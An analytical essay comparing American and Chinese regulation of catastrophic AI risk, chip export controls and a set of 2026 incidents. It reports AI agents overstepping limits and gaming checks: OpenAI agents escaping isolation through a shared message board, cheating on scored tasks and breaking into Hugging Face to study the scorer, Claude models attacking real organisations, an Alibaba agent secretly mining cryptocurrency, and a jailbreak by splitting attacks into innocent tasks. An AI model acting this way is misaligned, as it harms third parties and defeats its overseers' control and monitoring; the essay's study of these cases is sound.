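The United States has no national law on catastrophic AI risk, so the main duties come from states. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, made California the first state to regulate this kind of risk, according to the Center for AI Safety. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model could do so by helping with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, by committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), this definition is consistent with the most severe tier in China's plan for natural disasters. California and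 China apparently have similar ideas of what a catastrophe is, but only California requires AI developers to report on the risk of causing one.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models. This is the clearest legal duty on internal deployment in either country, and a developer could violate it with a model it never releases.

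SB 53 mainly prohibits companies from withholding safety information or lying about it, and sets no standard for how safe a model must be. Each company writes its own framework and can weaken it if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause would have been legal under this rule. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Because the large-developer rules apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, one fine can't exceed 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

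California's law probably doesn't apply to the Chinese developers. It covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and ChinaTalk estimates that the largest Chinese training runs were still well below that in October 2026. California filings are therefore a poor basis for comparing the two countries' companies, since the five American companies have to file and the six Chinese ones probably don't.

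New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is broadly similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Its signatories are five companies that train frontier models (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chip company Nvidia. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, according to the Associated Press. An auditor could look at internal use as well as public releases.

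The strongest American action in 2026 came under export-control law. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos system with added safeguards. Within days the Commerce Department ordered it suspended under a directive that cited national security, according to the Future of Life Institute, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable, but the suspension shows that the federal government can quickly stop a model from a leading American company.

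The suspension worked because Anthropic hadn't published Fable 5's weights. Expert Insights' *New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos* questioned whether restrictions on Western models could hold when Z.ai was giving away GLM-5.2 that same month. The headline is exaggerated, since GLM-5.2 earned less than half as many points as Mythos Preview in CAISI's attack-building test, but the concern still applies to any capability that an open model does match.

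The table compares the main measures. Only the framework is voluntary.

| Measure | Catastrophic risk | Internal deployment | Public content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese registration and security assessment | Little | No | Yes, especially political content |
| Chinese ethics reviews (April 2026) | Possibly, for high-risk projects | Yes, reviews come before the work | Not the main purpose |
| Chinese policy on agents (May 2026) | Partly, as operational loss of control | Unclear | Not the main purpose |
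| TC260's Framework 3.0 | Yes | Partly, in advice on development | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes | Broadly as in California | No |
| Suspension of Fable 5 | Yes, on national security grounds | Aimed at the release | No |

Chinese law requires approval before a model is released to the public, but the approval process is mostly used to control content. American state law addresses catastrophic risks through disclosure requirements. Neither country requires a company to prove that a model is safe from catastrophic misuse before using or releasing it.

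### Accountability or political control?

Chinese regulation arguably gives companies a stronger baseline of accountability for safety than voluntary frameworks do, because a developer can't drop a legal duty when a competitor gets ahead. The Future of Life Institute's Index offers some support, since it attributes much of the Chinese companies' ratings to regulation. Asia Society similarly found that Chinese developers tend to treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of their own.

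Remler rejects this reading. He argues that Chinese AI governance is "an instrument of political control", not safety regulation in the Western sense, and that its rules are meant to keep AI systems loyal to the party and visible to the state. He points out that the 2025 version of TC260's framework counted "challenges to existing social order" as a safety risk. AI Safety in China reported that one vice-chair of TC260's AI safety group comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which fits his view to some extent.

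The two readings can both be true, because a company can be strictly accountable to a government that cares mostly about politics. The evidence suggests that rules written for political reasons also make models safer in other ways, but only against ordinary harms. On the Index, Chinese companies nearly matched American ones on current harms but fell far behind on testing for catastrophic dangers, which the launch assessment hardly requires. GLM-5.2 had to satisfy Chinese content rules if Z.ai offered it to the Chinese public, yet CAISI found its safeguards weak on biology and on hacking tasks with no stated criminal purpose.

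Political rules can also serve safety, and Remler's argument goes too far if it means they never can. Filters, account monitoring and the power to delay a launch would all help against weapons as well as dissent. The Chinese Communist Party also has its own reasons to fear losing control of an AI system, since it fears losing control of society. And if Chinese developers do mostly what the rules require, adding a serious biology test to the existing assessment could change every company's practice at once. In the United States, the same change would take a new law or an agreement among five companies. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers called leaving everything to government guidance "complete passivity" in controlling highly advanced AI, since companies that wait for instructions will do nothing about a danger the government hasn't noticed.

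### What Beijing can demand

Remler's main concern is what the Chinese state can do with its companies' systems, however carefully the companies build them. He cites the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges every organisation and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts", and the Cybersecurity Law, which requires cooperation with the security services. He also points to military-civil fusion, a strategy that became a national priority in 2017 and aims to make civilian advances available to the armed forces. A national AI plan from the same year also calls for research to move in both directions between military and civilian projects. Remler argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political space to refuse if the party asks.

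From this he concludes that any Chinese company can serve as a tool of state power. He worries about better weapons and cyberattacks, more effective surveillance and censorship, and foreign countries becoming dependent on Chinese technology. Some of the harm could happen without an order from Beijing, because anyone who downloads a model trained under Chinese content rules also gets its political slant.

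The legal part of this argument is strong, but a law that compels cooperation doesn't show how often the state demands it, and the evidence on that is harder to judge. Remler himself says that practical friction slows the army's adoption of civilian technology, and Alibaba and Z.ai deny American allegations that they have military ties. Still, a secret demand would leave little public trace, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak reassurance.

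The power to compel also matters less for published models. The Chinese army doesn't need to order Moonshot to hand over Kimi K3, because it can download the weights like anyone else. Compulsion matters more for what a company keeps to itself, such as its users' data, its engineers' time, unreleased models and undisclosed software flaws. By this argument, Alibaba's closed Qwen 4 gives the Chinese government an advantage over foreign governments that an open model wouldn't, although closing the weights also makes the model harder for criminals to misuse.

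Legal limits on the Chinese state are hard to find. The third of the scholars' draft AI laws, from Nanjing University, does include articles on the government's own use of AI and would prohibit "large-scale unlawful surveillance". But it is only a proposal, and it would still leave the state a lot of room, because the state writes the laws that determine which surveillance is unlawful.

### What Washington can demand

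American companies have moved closer to the military too. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually dropped their bans on military use between 2024 and 2026 and joined xAI in seeking defence work. The American armed forces prominently used AI to choose targets in their campaign against Iran, in which some strikes killed many civilians.

Anthropic's experience shows that a company can refuse the government, but that refusing may achieve little. The company rejected the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because it objected to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. Reporters later asked Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines"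 because a human had made the final decision. The limit Anthropic had fought for required only that a human decide, so it offered no protection against bad human decisions. It is also unclear how Amodei would find out about a breach if he didn't know how the military had used the model.

A refusal protects against the state only if other suppliers refuse as well. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five American developers would turn down a particular demand with a probability of 70 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that all five refuse is

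0.7⁵ = 17 per cent

so the government would find a willing supplier about five times in six. The public argument that follows a refusal may be a better protection than the refusal itself, because it gives courts, journalists and Congress something to act on. Chinese companies have much less chance of starting such an argument.

Washington can also compel companies. It can get court orders for user data, and the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put government orders first. The suspension of Fable 5 was also compulsory. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree, records that in June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security in addition to an order on frontier AI. The difference between the two countries is therefore one of degree, but it is large, because an American company can sue, publish its objections and stay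 in business, and voters can remove the government that made the demand.

This comparison depends on who is making it. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. A Chinese official could accept everything Remler writes about state power and conclude that American developers are the ones who should be slowed.

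### Why the two grounds need separate evidence

The argument from state control doesn't need Chinese developers to be careless. The risk formula used earlier shows why. It gave a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if a Chinese developer builds the decisive system and 10 per cent if an American one does. Each figure can be split into harm from carelessness and harm from deliberate use by whoever controls the system. (Adding the two is a fair approximation when both are small.) Here are two illustrative ways to reach the same totals:

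| | Chinese developer | American developer |
|---|---|---|
| State control is the problem | 5 careless + 10 deliberate = 15 | 7 careless + 3 deliberate = 10 |
| Safety practice is the problem | 10 careless + 5 deliberate = 15 | 5 careless + 5 deliberate = 10 |

Slowing Chinese developers reduces the total risk by the same amount in both cases, even though they are the more careful side in the first. But if Chinese companies halved the risk from carelessness, the Chinese total in the second case would fall to 10, and there would no longer be a reason to slow them. In the first case it would fall only to 12.5, and someone could still reasonably support keeping the controls.

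Evidence of one kind of risk therefore isn't evidence of the other. The National Intelligence Law, for example, isn't evidence that DeepSeek tests its models badly. Remler mixes the two kinds of risk when he cites CAISI's 2025 finding that DeepSeek agents were easy to hijack. That is a fault in the product, and it would also affect Chinese intelligence officers who relied on the same agents. GLM-5.2's later success against hijacking weakens the safety argument, but not his argument about the party.

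The two kinds of risk can affect each other. A state may skip tests if it rushes a system into military use, or prevent an accident by ordering a halt, as the CAC could. But these are claims about particular decisions, and they need evidence beyond the form of government.

The two reasons for selective slowing also lead to different policies. If the reason is safety practice, chip controls should loosen for a Chinese company that tests well, and DeepSeek's decision to pay for an outside assessment should count in its favour. xAI would then be an awkward exception on the American side. If the reason is state control, the controls should cover every company that Beijing can command, including the most careful, whatever DeepSeek publishes about its safeguards. Chinese developers who believed this was Washington's real reason would have no incentive to improve their safety practices to get more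 chips.

Remler recommends that the American government test Chinese models quickly, warn about their flaws and share what it learns with allies, but he doesn't recommend slowing anyone. He also argues that officials should look at what Chinese systems can already do, because comparing them with American models makes officials complacent when the American lead grows. Some of the harms he describes, such as Chinese dominance of an industry, aren't catastrophic risks from AI. People may want to prevent them, but they don't belong in an argument that selective slowing makes advanced AI safer.

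## Capability, internal use and recorded incidents

American companies have more capable models than Chinese companies and use them more. They may therefore be more dangerous at present, even if they are also more careful.

### The risks of being ahead

American developers usually reach a dangerous capability first, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical in cybersecurity. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a set of attack-building tasks on which Moonshot's Kimi K3 had scored 32 per cent in July. Because some of the tasks might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second set from 20 more recent flaws. While working on those, Astra found and used two other flaws that were previously unknown. If Chinese developers are about six months behind, the risk of an accident involving this level of skill comes mostly from American developers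 during those six months.

An accident could happen during internal deployment, when a developer uses its own models inside the company, often before or without a public release. Safeguards can be weaker at that stage, partly because testers want to see everything the model can do. OpenAI accepts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needs stronger monitoring and containment at every stage of training.

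The best outside evidence on internal use is the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. The agents couldn't yet have made one that would withstand serious countermeasures, but METR expected this limit to weaken substantially within months.

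Any of the four companies could have withdrawn without METR announcing it. METR says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, so the report is more likely to understate the problem than to exaggerate it. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer took part, so the report can't show whether their internal agents are safer than those of the four companies.

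Anthropic also hands a growing share of its research to AI. It reported in September that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic measured this itself, using its own models as raters, so the exact figure deserves some caution. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the bottleneck. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers its research significantly faster because of AI, though not yet twice as fast.

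That bottleneck gives a company a reason to check less. Suppose, for illustration, that doing the work takes 75 per cent of a project's time and checking it takes 25 per cent. Halving the checks would save 12.5 per cent of the time. Now suppose AI does the work ten times as fast. The project takes

7.5 + 25 = 32.5 per cent

of its original time, and halving the checks would cut this to 20 per cent, a saving of nearly two-fifths. So the pressure to skip checks grows as AI does more of the work, and at an AI company that work can include training and monitoring the next model.

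DeepSeek's staff survey about V4-Pro suggests that Chinese developers also use their models internally. But running thousands of agents takes a lot of chips, and a less capable agent can do less damage if it misbehaves. The case that American developers are now the larger danger is therefore strong for loss of control. It is weaker for misuse, because Chinese companies publish the most capable open-weight models.

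### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, American developers' models broke into other organisations' systems several times. The table of the main cases draws mostly on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a running list kept by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). The Australian case comes from iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data*.

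| When | Developer | What the models got into or attacked | Who made it public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face's servers, credentials and some private data | Hugging Face on 16 July, without knowing the culprit; OpenAI on 21 July | 5 days, then 10 days, from the first break-in |
| From April | Anthropic | Three organisations, including a database with customer or business data in live use | Anthropic on 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
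| Not disclosed | Meta | One unnamed company | The Information, then Meta, on 5 August | Unknown |
| May | Google | Three companies | Google on 18 September, after a newspaper asked | About four months |
| May | OpenAI | RubyGems, a public library of software | Outside researchers in September | About four months |
| Before the September apology | OpenAI | Four Australian government sites, including a Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI, which apologised in September | Not established |

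The Hugging Face break-in is the best-documented incident. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with agents it meant to keep isolated from each other and from the internet. Some of them found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on this message board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face.

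Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. METR found that the agents worked out within hours how to produce the answers by cheating. They then spent most of their effort on making the answers look legitimate, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. This gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't run the check they were trying to fool.

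A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible, so a safety rule that applied only at release would not have covered it. The agents also got into OpenAI's own systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Agents that could disable their own monitoring would be much harder to stop, though OpenAI doesn't report that these agents did so.

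OpenAI also found that its training may have encouraged this behaviour. In one case, an agent was supposed to recreate some software, but it broke into the original, copied it and got a high reward. This kind of training reinforces whatever earns the reward, so the process that makes agents more capable can also make them more likely to break rules. If AI designs and checks more of the training, people may have fewer chances to notice this.

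In Anthropic's three cases, by contrast, the company told Claude that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the test set-up gave it access. Claude then treated real organisations as part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 carried on even after recognising that its target was real. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but reasoned its way back to the view that everything was simulated, and software it published ran on 15 real systems. A newer internal model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic attributes the incidents more to operational failure than to the models' motives, which is fair for how the models reached the internet but less so for Opus 4.7's decision to continue.

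An outside testing company, Irregular, was involved in Anthropic's three cases, in Meta's and Google's cases, and in another that OpenAI disclosed. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. The incidents at the four American developers in the table are therefore not four independent signs of carelessness, although each developer could have checked the test environment's isolation itself. A developer that never hired Irregular would have avoided these particular incidents whether or not it was careful.

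Government testers had a similar problem. UK AISI deliberately gave agents internet access for tests in late July, and the agents took unsanctioned action against real targets in 19 of 122 attempts. None of the attacks succeeded. In Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic says that in one of these runs it was "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began". Anthropic has also disclosed less serious cases, including one in which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam.

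### Chinese cases

*Let It Flow*, a December 2025 paper by researchers affiliated with Alibaba, describes the clearest Chinese case, which involved an AI agent called ROME. During training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall repeatedly flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The researchers first treated this as an ordinary security problem, then found that the traffic coincided with times when the agent was running code. ROME had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted some of the training chips to mining cryptocurrency, though its tasks required neither. The researchers then tightened the training environment and added safety training.

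This account comes from the developers, and outsiders can't check it against the training logs. It is still credible, because the researchers gained little by admitting they had lost control of their agent. They describe the incident in a long technical paper about how they built ROME, so someone looking only for incident announcements could easily miss it.

ROME and OpenAI's agents were all in training or testing, had no malicious user, and did things their developers hadn't asked for. The damage from ROME seems to have stayed within Alibaba's own systems, whereas OpenAI's agents harmed another company. But ROME was a much weaker model, so the difference may be due more to its limited ability than to greater care by Alibaba.

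Other possible Chinese cases are harder to classify. India's cybersecurity agency announced on 15 October that agents from several AI companies had got into Indian organisations' live systems during tests. According to Khaleej Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026), the agency didn't name the companies, so nobody can assign these cases to either country. The agency also investigated criminals who had used freely available AI tools to break into Indian systems for money. If some of those tools were Chinese open models, the harm would add to the risk from Chinese releases but wouldn't appear in any list of incidents at Chinese developers. A list based on developers' reports will undercount misuse of the strongest open models, most of which are Chinese, because developers can't see what people do with downloaded copies.

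### What the counts can show

Raw incident counts are unreliable even for a single event. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents has two entries for what appears to be the same Meta break-in. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) reports that the model altered another company's internal systems, while *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports that no damage occurred. Adding up the entries would count the Meta break-in twice, but the attack on Hugging Face by 700 agents might count as one incident.

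More seriously, the number of incidents that a company reports depends on four things:

reported incidents = test runs × incidents per run × share detected × share disclosed

Of these, only the rate per run comes close to measuring how safe the models and tests are. Anthropic's review gives a rough estimate of it. The company examined 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six that led to break-ins, or about one in 23,500.

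Suppose a Chinese developer had the same rate but a tenth as many runs. It would expect 0.6 break-ins. If it detected half of them and disclosed half of those, it would expect to report only 0.15. Treating the runs as independent, the chance of it reporting none is

e^(−0.15) = 86 per cent

A developer whose models broke in five times as often as Anthropic's would expect to report 0.75 break-ins, and would still have a 47 per cent chance of reporting none. If we first thought it equally likely that a developer was this much worse or as safe as Anthropic, a blank record would raise the probability that it was as safe only to about 65 per cent. A blank record is even weaker evidence than this suggests because the runs weren't independent: four of Anthropic's six break-ins hit the same organisation. A short Chinese list is therefore slight evidence of safer conduct, and is almost as consistent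 with developers not reporting their incidents.

Victims often don't supply the missing information. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the break-in to its systems, and none of the Indian organisations had either. Hugging Face did notice, but couldn't tell whose agent it was. A similar break-in by a Chinese model could easily stay secret unless the developer chose to disclose it. Chinese companies have a general duty to report cybersecurity incidents, but mainly to the authorities, so a company could comply without the public learning anything.

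Outsiders are also more likely to find the incidents they look for. After OpenAI's disclosures, researchers knew what its agents' activity looked like and found more of it on public wikis and RubyGems. When the Wikimedia Foundation searched its own sites, it focused on agents operated by OpenAI and found some. Transluce, a research group, found failed attempts to hack a Canadian government archive and thought they were consistent with OpenAI's agents, but couldn't be confident. OpenAI's openness therefore probably increased the number of incidents recorded for it. Nobody seems to have searched as hard for traces of DeepSeek's or Alibaba's agents.

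Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that China might be keeping very good models private. If so, Chinese internal deployment could be riskier than it appears from the public models. But Stamos was speculating, and the shortage of chips makes it unlikely that Chinese companies are running a secret model well ahead of the American ones at a similar scale. There is more reason to suspect unreported accidents with models as capable as the public ones. The Future of Life Institute credits Z.ai with some arrangements for responding to incidents and reducing risks from internal use, but this doesn't show how often the company has needed them.

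### Whose risk was the 2025 espionage campaign?

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The operators got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the attack into innocent-looking tasks and claiming to work for a legitimate security company. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. After detecting the campaign in mid-September, Anthropic banned the accounts, told victims and worked with the authorities.

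This incident belongs on Anthropic's list if incidents are sorted by developer, because its model did the hacking and its safeguards failed, but on China's if they are sorted by perpetrator. It supports the argument from state control because it is evidence about how the Chinese state might use a powerful system. No Chinese developer was involved, so it isn't evidence that DeepSeek or any other is careless.

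The group used Claude, an American model, so slowing Chinese developers wouldn't have prevented the campaign, though slowing Anthropic might have delayed it. Chip controls could even have contributed a little to the campaign, by keeping Chinese models behind and making Claude the better tool.

Supporters of the chip controls can reasonably answer that Anthropic was able to detect the group and shut it out because Claude was closed. If there had been an equally good Chinese open model, the group could have run it in private, and perhaps nobody would have found out how the attacks worked. This is a reason to keep the most capable models closed and monitored, wherever they come from. It supports chip controls only to the extent that they delay models that would escape such monitoring.

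Anthropic's attribution deserves some caution too, because the company publicly argues for chip controls and benefits if people see Chinese state hackers as a major threat. But it gained little by admitting that its safeguards had failed. Whatever the exact attribution, one campaign can count against either country, depending on whether incidents are listed by the model used or by the people responsible.

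### Found, reported and fixed?

American companies can reply that a long list of incidents is a sign of a working safety system. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. It told its testing partner and began contacting the affected organisations four days later. OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and brought in METR. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, OpenAI also expects them to pause the activity that triggered it. Other companies can learn from a failure only if it is disclosed, and Anthropic found its break-ins because OpenAI had disclosed its own.

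Some of the fixes may be working. OpenAI built a test from the hardest hacking tasks, in which a model could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. But the test is OpenAI's own, and by late September the company had delayed Astra's successor over unauthorised behaviour. Either the improvement hadn't carried over to the new model or it didn't extend beyond situations like those in the test.

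The reply also gives the companies too much credit for finding the problems. An OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI then learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's announcement. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI took about a week after the break-in to realise its own agents were responsible. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It already had such monitors for much of its training and internal coding, but hadn't turned them on for these tests.

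The companies also didn't report everything promptly. Google knew about its model's break-ins in July but told the public only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked. It said that the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the target as a real company. That account is reassuring, but other developers would also have wanted to hear it, since it suggests that a model can detect a mistake and stop. Fortune (2026) reports that The Information broke the Meta story before Meta confirmed it, and Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's statement "very brief and vague". The public still doesn't know which company the Meta incident affected or when it happened.

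METR's inquiry was a step towards outside scrutiny, but OpenAI set its limits. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. The attack on RubyGems, in May, fell outside those dates. METR writes that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. The report helps to establish what happened at Hugging Face, but it can't show whether OpenAI had disclosed its other incidents.

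Most public disclosure remains voluntary. A letter on the Meta case from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties. California requires reports of serious incidents within 15 days, but these go to the state, so a long public silence doesn't necessarily mean a company broke the law.

Honest reporting is good evidence of better safety practice, but it does little to show that American developers pose less total risk today. Suppose one developer reports three break-ins and another hides three. The first is behaving better, and others can learn from its mistakes, which should make its models safer over time. But the harm to the victims is the same in both cases.

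The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's findings. To compare countries, the logs would also need to include incidents that nobody outside the company noticed and the number of runs that went normally. Anthropic's figure of 141,006 runs is useful for such a comparison, but Alibaba's account of ROME has no equivalent.

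## How slowing one side changes the practices of both

Chip export controls can change how careful developers are as well as how fast they progress. A Chinese company short of chips might skip tests, copy more from American models or become less willing to cooperate on safety. An American company with a longer lead might use it for safety work or just go faster. As the earlier break-even example showed, fairly modest changes of this kind could cancel the benefit of a delay. The size of these changes depends partly on how much the controls actually slow anyone.

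### How much slowing occurs

After talking to people at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Alvin Wang Graylin and Paul Triolo reported for Asia Society that Chinese developers in July 2026 still trained their leading models mostly on Nvidia Blackwell-class hardware, through partners abroad. They did so because Huawei's AI chips lagged the best foreign ones by about two generations, according to developers, one of whom called them "less than H100". Moonshot had allegedly used Blackwells in Southeast Asia. Training on Huawei chips was also possible, since Z.ai had trained a version of GLM-5.2 on them.

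The November rule targets the renting of chips offshore, and if it works, Chinese companies will need domestic chips sooner. Huawei offers the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links up to 8,192 chips to work as one large computer. Graylin expects this approach to help with training but to help much less with the cost of serving customers. He also cites congressional projections that China will make a chip equal to Nvidia's H200 in 2028. He thinks the controls are a real burden and nobody is evading them cleanly, but that further tightening achieves less and less because companies have reorganised to cope with the shortage.

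The Institute for Progress's estimate that 16 times the computing power should give a lead of about 13 months, which ChinaTalk reports, allows a rough calculation. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so if every doubling adds the same amount of time, each is worth

13 / 4 = 3.25 months

Halving Chinese developers' computing power would then put them a little over three months further behind. The true relationship between computing power and the lag is surely less regular, and a sudden loss of rented chips might do more damage than a gradual shortage. But the estimate suggests that even a drastic new restriction would add months rather than years to their lag.

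### Do chips limit safety tests?

Several Chinese participants told Graylin that the controls make AI less safe. They argued that companies with too few chips are more likely to cut corners, and that the United States would let them have more computing power if it really put safety first. These participants are unnamed and have an interest in looser controls. The request Graylin heard most often was for Washington to remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists.

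Their argument has some merit. Filtering every message and monitoring a company's own agents both require chips. So does testing how dangerous an open model could become, because it involves training a malicious version, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Chinese engineers also spend time adapting their models to Huawei's chips, when they could have spent it on safety.

But many of the tests missing from DeepSeek's V4 report would cost little to run. At DeepSeek's advertised price, a thousand attempts at one of UK AISI's long simulated attacks would cost about $1,200. CAISI's jailbreak test of GLM-5.2 started from 30 requests, and Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of a DeepSeek model without funding or special access from DeepSeek.

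Suppose, for illustration, that a developer uses 2 per cent of its chips for safety tests and the controls then cost it a third of its chips. To run the same tests it would need

2 / (2/3) = 3 per cent

of the chips it had left. A company that gave up its tests to save that one percentage point can't have valued them much in the first place.

Developers' priorities seem to explain most of the missing tests, although limited access to chips may restrict safety work that needs more computing power. Alibaba is far richer than Z.ai but did no better on the Future of Life Institute's Index, and xAI and Mistral, which American chip controls don't target, did worse than either. Graylin himself found that Chinese developers already considered the government's safety rules burdensome, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities.

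The controls could more plausibly do harm by adding time pressure. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while there is evidence that Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. A company that is behind loses customers every week it waits, so putting it further behind could lead it to shorten its testing, much as in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race. Z.ai's two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3's weights shows that a company can resist this pressure.

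### Copying from American models

Distillation is partly a substitute for chips, so chip controls make it more attractive. KPBS reports that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of Claude and GPT. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation. According to NDTV, Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot had sent Claude nearly 300,000 requests from Moonshot's users and passed off the answers as its own.

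The safety worry is that a copy can easily acquire the original model's abilities without its safeguards. A developer that wants better coding will collect useful answers and throw away refusals. It can't copy Anthropic's filters or account monitoring, because those aren't part of the model's answers.

Copying may work less well for the most dangerous skills, though. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, a model trained on Claude's answers would have few examples of such work to learn from. That could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but scored less than half as high as the leading American models on ExploitBench. If so, American filters both stop direct misuse and keep the most dangerous skills out of copied models.

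This explanation is still a guess. A shortage of chips could also have held K3 back. Moonshot later found that better general coding data improved its next model's hacking, so a model that copies coding skill may gain hacking skill too. Copying doesn't excuse K3's weak refusals, because Moonshot could have trained the model to refuse afterwards.

American companies have begun to make copying harder. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use filters to spot extraction attempts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says testers trying to recover hidden reasoning once succeeded 54 per cent of the time and now succeed less than 1 per cent. These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its measures. A grey market in China resells access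 to Claude, and some resellers also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding a coding agent's reasoning also leaves its actions visible, and coding is where Chinese developers seem to have copied most.

The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 months of the American lead, or two doublings of computing power by the rough rule above. Stopping distillation completely would set Chinese developers back about as much as taking away three-quarters of their chips, but would leave them the chips they need for safety tests. It might not be any friendlier than taking away chips, since Beijing already describes the distillation accusations as part of an American attempt at monopoly.

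### What Amodei says about China and the lead

*The Free World Must Prevail* makes the buffer argument: "Every month of lead will matter for safety too." In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gave developers even an extra year or two to work on alignment (making models reliably do what people intend) before AI reaches critical levels of capability. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm it. He proposed that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and that their governments then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

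According to Bauschard's summary, Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the size of the American lead, because Chinese projects could overtake them if they slowed further. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he thinks the chip controls he wants, together with better security at AI companies, could widen that lead over the next three to five years.

A lead of about six months is too short to cover a slowdown of one or two years. Even with the two extra months that ChinaTalk allows for models kept in-house, Amodei's plan requires either a much longer lead or China's cooperation.

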